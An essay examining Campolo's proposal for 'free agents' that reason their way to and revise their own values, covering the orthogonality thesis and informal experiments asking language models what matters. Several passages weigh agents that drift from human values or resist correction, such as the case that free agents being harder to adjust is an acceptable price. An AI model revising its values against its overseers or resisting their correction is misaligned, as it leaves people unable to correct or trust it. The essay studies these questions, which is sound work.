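Another difficulty is explaining why a conclusion in the workspace should affect *f* at all. Campolo addresses this with a story about a robot that acts on programmed rules. It also has programmed rules for storing beliefs, including one that makes it believe yellow is the most important colour as soon as it sees something yellow. At first this belief has no effect. But the robot also has a monitor that compares its actions with its beliefs about value. When the monitor detects a conflict, it stores an action that fits the belief better, makes the robot take that action the next time the situation arises, and then overwrites the old rule. Eventually the robot picks yellow shoes over red ones.

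To get a free agent, Campolo replaces the silly rule about yellow with beliefs that the agent reaches by its own reasoning. The story shows that simple mechanisms are enough to turn a belief about value into a habit. It also shows that the motivation comes from the monitor the engineers installed, since without it the robot could go on believing in yellow and wearing red. Campolo allows that an agent with such an added mechanism may not be entirely free, but points out that it could still form values its designers never foresaw. He also offers a shorter solution, which is to define beliefs about value as beliefs that make the agent update its evaluation. He acknowledges that this definition answers the objection by assuming the motivation that beliefs are said to lack.

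Campolo expects free agents to become moral in roughly the way he thinks people do. As people learn about the world, they notice patterns in their own behaviour and realise that they could pursue other goals. They then ask which goals are worth pursuing, and many conclude that conscious experience matters. He claims only that an agent may do the same. In a very simple environment, reasoning might bring no advantage, and the agent would never learn to reason or revise anything. People might not have formed the concepts of good and bad if nothing had ever felt good or bad to them, and the only living being on Earth might never extend those concepts to anyone else.

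These conditions matter for the hospital robot, because an ordinary robot feels neither pleasure nor pain. Campolo says the capacity for both, along with empathy and language, might have to be present, and leaves the question to experiments. *Free agents* contains no code and reports no experiments. In a note added in 2025, Campolo wrote that the toy model underspecifies many details.

### Forces that compete for control

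In a 2026 essay, Campolo gives a different account of how an agent could come to be governed by its own reasoning. He borrows the idea of a wanton from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A wanton acts on its strongest desire but has no preference about which desire that should be. Frankfurt thought that young children and non-human animals are wantons.

In Campolo's model, each force acting on a wanton is a vector, a list with one number for each available action. The wanton adds the vectors and takes the action with the highest total. One force represents what seems worth doing, and reasoning affects it. The others include reflexes, habits and emotions. The numbers below are invented to show how the model works.

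| Force | Busy corridor | Slow route |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | 2 | 1 |
| Saving battery | 1 | 0 |
| What seems worth doing | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 3 | 4 |

The robot takes the slow route. Without the third force, the totals would be 3 and 1, and it would take the corridor. Removing either of the other forces would not change its choice. Campolo says that reasoning is the main force moving an agent when it is the only one whose removal would change the action, as it is here.

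By reasoning about itself, the wanton notices that several forces push it in different directions, and that it would act differently if its reasoning were different. It then asks whether it might be wrong about what is worth doing, and whether it would be better to follow instinct. To answer, it uses methods it learned on other problems, such as estimating its uncertainty and judging how close it is to a solution. Campolo expects it to conclude that acting on a reliable way of working out what is worth doing seems better than acting in any other way. It now prefers one of its forces to the rest, so it is no longer a wanton.

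None of this determines what will seem worth doing. Campolo assumes, without proof, that there is a class of reasoning agents who, once they know enough, agree that reducing suffering and promoting wellbeing are among the most worthwhile things to do, and that the wanton belongs to this class. If he had assumed instead that such agents agree on collecting stamps, nearly every other step would still hold, and the agent would end up collecting stamps with its own full approval. The model may explain how an agent comes to endorse its values, but those values are moral only because of the assumption.

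Campolo has argued for the assumption elsewhere, partly with a thought experiment. In the first version, you can press a button to spare yourself intense suffering, and most people would press it. In the second, a stranger will suffer instead, and you will feel no guilt, pity or satisfaction whatever you do. Campolo hopes that you would still press it, and infers that suffering seems important to a reasoner no matter whose it is. But stipulating that you will feel no pity does not stop pity from influencing how you judge the story, because you have spent your life among people you care about. Even if the argument succeeds, it applies only to conscious agents that can feel good or bad, and not to a robot that feels nothing.

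### Asking language models what matters

One can look for agreement among reasoners. For *Language models know what matters and the foundations of ethics better than you*, published in April 2026, Campolo asked several models, including Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Olmo 3, whether some things matter and are worth doing something about. Most of the prompts told the model to reason impartially from evidence. Some also told it to argue for nihilism, argue for the opposite view, and then decide which was more convincing.

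The models tended to answer that some things matter, basing this on suffering, wellbeing and consciousness. The order of the arguments did not seem to explain the result. But when the prompt was only "Does anything matter?", the answers were more existentialist or nihilistic. Campolo describes his results as preliminary, since they come from only about 20 to 30 exchanges.

Campolo considers several explanations. The models might say that suffering matters because it sounds nice, since companies train them to be helpful, honest and harmless. He doubts that this is the main cause, because a version of Mistral that will explain how to build a bomb gave much the same answers. The models might instead be giving an average of what moral philosophers have written. He finds this more plausible but not fully convincing, because he would expect such an average to give more space to Aristotle and Kant.

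The test with Mistral is good evidence against one explanation, but it cannot distinguish reasoning from imitation. Agreement is impressive only if the parties could not have copied it, and all the models learned from text by human beings, who suffer and often write about it. A reader of *Free agents* similarly pointed out that people around the world have also converged on Coca-Cola, Taylor Swift and jeans. He contrasted this with the legend of the Septuagint, in which some seventy scholars translated the Hebrew scriptures in isolation from one another and produced the same text.

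Campolo has since proposed a procedure that would make the test fairer:

1. Take a language model that has learned only to continue text, or train a new one on data without moral philosophy or politics.
2. Train it to solve problems by reasoning, but give it no ethical dilemmas.
3. Ask it to make the best case for and against the view that some things matter, reach a conclusion, and propose a change to itself that reflects both the conclusion and the reasoning.
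4. Read the proposal and carry it out if it seems sensible.
5. Repeat until further changes make little difference.

Campolo has tried only the third step, on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had already had moral training. Claude concluded that suffering is bad and flourishing good because of what these experiences are like for those who have them. It had some confidence in this view but much less in particular moral conclusions. The change it proposed was a long set of instructions for careful reasoning rather than a list of rules. Campolo considers this an improvement on an earlier experiment in which Gemini adopted a fixed principle of maximising "the Total Integral of Conscious Valence", roughly the total of good experience minus bad.

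Claude also acknowledged a gap in its argument. Even if suffering is bad for the person who suffers, it does not follow that anyone else has a reason to prevent it. A selfish robot, unlike a moral one, could accept that suffering is bad for others and still see no reason to prevent it.

It tried to reduce the problem with a wager. If suffering matters and the agent ignores it, something terrible happens, whereas if nothing matters, the agent loses little by helping. Suppose *p* is the probability that suffering of size *S* is bad, and *q* the probability that it is good. Preventing it is then worth

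(*p* − *q*) × *S*

The possibility that nothing matters does not affect the decision, so even a near-nihilist should help if *p* is greater than *q*. But the wager cannot show that *p* is greater than *q*, and an agent with no evaluation has no obvious reason to think so.

A model trained without moral philosophy would be a better test than any of these, but still an imperfect one. Its training data would still contain novels, medical advice and letters of complaint, all of which show what people want to avoid. A model also might not act on its answers to philosophical questions, as happened with the models that drove tractors over pigs.

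### The orthogonality thesis

Campolo's hope seems to conflict with the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). According to this thesis, almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. For example, a machine could be brilliant at chemistry, persuasion and planning, and use all of these skills to make paperclips.

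Bostrom's thesis depends largely on his definition of intelligence. He means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is roughly what a world model and a planner provide. This leaves out any skill at choosing ends, so it is not surprising that the ends can vary. He adds that the thesis could be true even if there were objective moral facts that would motivate every fully rational being who understood them, because a machine might be highly intelligent in his sense without being fully rational.

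Campolo therefore accepts that the thesis is hard to refute, but he rejects the stronger claim that the values of intelligent agents are completely arbitrary. He imagines a robot that has an artificial brain very like a human one, feels pain, enjoys music and goes through school. Nobody would expect it to graduate caring only about cuddling elephants. Engineers could give it that single goal by overriding most of its brain, but then little of its own thinking would be left. He also rejects the claim that greater intelligence always brings better behaviour, because clever people have done atrocious things.

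The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig goes further, arguing that an agent's understanding of the world shapes both how it understands a goal and whether it thinks the goal worth having. He concludes that a generally intelligent agent would not keep just any goal. Campolo finds this view harder to defend than the orthogonality thesis because it implies that nobody could build a general intelligence with a different design.

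A reader of *Free agents* replied that human values can be far from arbitrary even if the values of intelligent agents in general are close to arbitrary, because any two people have a great deal in common that a machine need not share. He mentioned stories of attempts to teach sociopaths to care about others, in which the sociopaths came to understand other people's values better and used that knowledge to manipulate people. He only half remembered where he had read these stories, so they are weak evidence, but they illustrate how an agent could learn every fact about wellbeing and still not value it. He thought the initial evaluation was central and that Campolo seemed uninterested in it. Campolo answered that he expects some convergence but doesn't know how much, or from which starting points, and that he would lose interest in the initial evaluation only as experiments showed more convergence.

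They also disagreed about history. Campolo cites the philosopher Michael Huemer's argument that moral change over the centuries has been far from random, with a long trend towards liberal values. The reader objected that people naturally see any change towards their own opinions as progress. He added that globalisation makes countries poor sources of independent evidence, and that the treatment of farm animals has got worse. Campolo replied that people could not plausibly describe every trend as progress, and gave growing steel production as an example. That seems right, but even a real trend among humans would be weak evidence about a machine that started without human feelings.

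Much of this dispute comes from treating two different claims as one. The orthogonality thesis conflicts with the view that intelligence alone makes any agent moral, but it allows that some agents would become moral as they learned, given a suitable initial evaluation and way of reasoning. Hume's argument allows this too, since such an agent has an evaluative premise from the beginning. A designed starting point may therefore be enough even if knowledge alone is not. It is still an open question how much of the morality has to be in the starting point, and how many different starting points lead to the same morality.

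### What would count as evidence about value

Another reader was puzzled that the graph and the evaluation in *Free agents* contain no uncertainty, since each state has exactly one number. He wanted the agent to keep many possible world models and evaluations, give each a probability, and act cautiously while it was unsure. Campolo replied that the toy model is only indicative. In the essay, he expects a free agent to learn to reason under uncertainty about ordinary matters and then apply the same habits to its values.

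The reader also asked what the agent should treat as evidence about value. This omission matters because observing events may not provide any such evidence. Suppose the hospital robot gives equal probability to two hypotheses, that patients' falls are bad and that they are neutral. Falls happen on 20% of trips through the corridor whichever hypothesis is true, so watching them cannot favour either, and each probability stays at 0.5 even after a million trips.

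Now suppose it watches the nurses as well. If it assumes that nurses protest at 90% of bad events and 30% of neutral ones, a single protest raises the probability that falls are bad to

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75

After a few more protests, the robot will be almost certain. But it learned this only because it assumed that protests are a sign of badness. If it had swapped the two percentages, the same protest would have lowered the probability to 0.25. Uncertainty about values is useful, but an agent can reduce it only if it already has some link between observations and values, and observing falls cannot provide that link.

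The reader's own examples were harder. An agent should treat its culture's influence as a source of error if moral truth is the same everywhere, but as excellent evidence if moral truth depends on culture. He doubted that the agent could find out which is true, since philosophers have settled so little in over two thousand years. Campolo answered that some basic moral statements might hold everywhere while others vary, and that he would train agents in different environments to find out. He added that an agent without access to the truth might have to rely on human intuitions as the most reliable available. In that case, people would supply much of its evaluation after all.

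The same reader noticed that attaching a number to each state suits a consequentialist better than someone who thinks certain acts are wrong in themselves. Campolo thought this unimportant, because the agent's model could eventually represent the value of actions too. A state could include a record of how it came about, such as "the bystander is dead because the robot pushed him", but the agent would have to think of recording that.

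A third reader asked why an agent that rewrites its evaluation is any freer than one that maximises a fixed score. In his view, the proposal replaces the search for a safe set of values with the search for a safe process of learning values, which is a familiar problem in AI alignment. Campolo agreed that the whole process could in theory be described as pursuing a single fixed function, just as it could be described with the laws of physics, but he thinks it is more useful to say that the values change. Either way, a designer has to choose the process, and some processes will lead to values that nobody wants.

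### Whether an agent should revise its values

Campolo imagines building an AI in the year 1500. If it learned its morality from the people around it, it would approve of witch hunts. He wants an AI that could explain why they were wrong. Present-day morality probably contains mistakes too, and a machine with fixed values would preserve them. An agent that could reflect might find errors that people have overlooked. His example is the suffering of wild animals, which most people do not see as a problem that anyone should address.

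He also thinks reflection would make an agent more cautious. *Free agents* quotes the computer scientist Peter Eckersley, who argued that agents unsure of the right thing to do are more likely to tolerate the agency of others. But uncertainty restrains an agent only if the agent thinks it might be wrong, and reasoning can also remove doubt. An agent that revised its values for a long time might become very sure of the result.

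Campolo's other argument concerns misuse. A criminal with technical skill can retrain an obedient machine or replace its rules. Campolo expects this to be harder with a free agent, whose values would be part of a web of beliefs that support one another. Such agents would also be a problem for a would-be dictator, because they might change their minds about him. In experiments by Khursheed and colleagues, character training slowed a model's corruption but did not prevent it, which gives some reason to doubt Campolo's argument. But the experiments did not test an agent that had reasoned its own way to its values.

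If Campolo is right, the same resistance would frustrate honest engineers. If a hospital found that its robot had come to regard sedation as the kindest treatment for every patient, it would want to correct the robot quickly. Campolo recognises that free agents would be harder to adjust, but accepts this drawback because they would also be harder to abuse.

The most obvious worry is that an agent's values would drift away from people's. One reader thought this was likely, and that the new values would not necessarily be better. Campolo replied that this overestimates how much morality depends on instinct. Many people are instinctively averse to snakes and insects, yet some now care about the suffering of both. He thinks that such concern relies heavily on reasoning and would weaken, but not vanish, in a person who lost all empathy. The example shows that reasoning can lead people to overcome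 their instincts, but it is weaker evidence that reasoning would lead a machine in the same direction, since everyone who worries about insects had a human childhood.

Small errors could also accumulate. Suppose each revision has a 99% chance of leaving the robot's concern for patients intact, and nothing restores that concern once it is lost. The chance that it survives 100 revisions is 0.99^100, or about 37%. An agent that could detect and undo its bad revisions would do better, but it would have to judge them by its current values, which may already have changed.

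People could check each revision, as Campolo's procedure for language models requires. That would catch the robot that plans to sedate everyone, but it would probably also have caught the machine of 1500, because its owners would have mistaken its case against witch hunts for a malfunction. People can learn less from an agent the more strictly they insist that its conclusions look sensible to them.

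Keeping thought separate from action eases this conflict. An agent that can only give advice can criticise its owners' morality without being able to impose its own, and they can take their time considering its reasons. One of the readers remained uneasy about experiments with several free agents much cleverer than people, because the agents might fight over their moral disagreements. Campolo thought such fears were exaggerated and noted that his experiments don't need superhuman machines. When asked how to choose which agents to put into wide use, he said no single person should decide.

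A hospital robot that carries medicine has to do more than give advice, because it moves through corridors with patients in them. Its designers could let it reconsider how much a delay matters, or whether waking a patient counts as harm, but not let it change the ban on injuring people. The robot then could not correct a mistake in the ban, but for this kind of machine that is a much smaller risk than letting it reason its way out of the ban.
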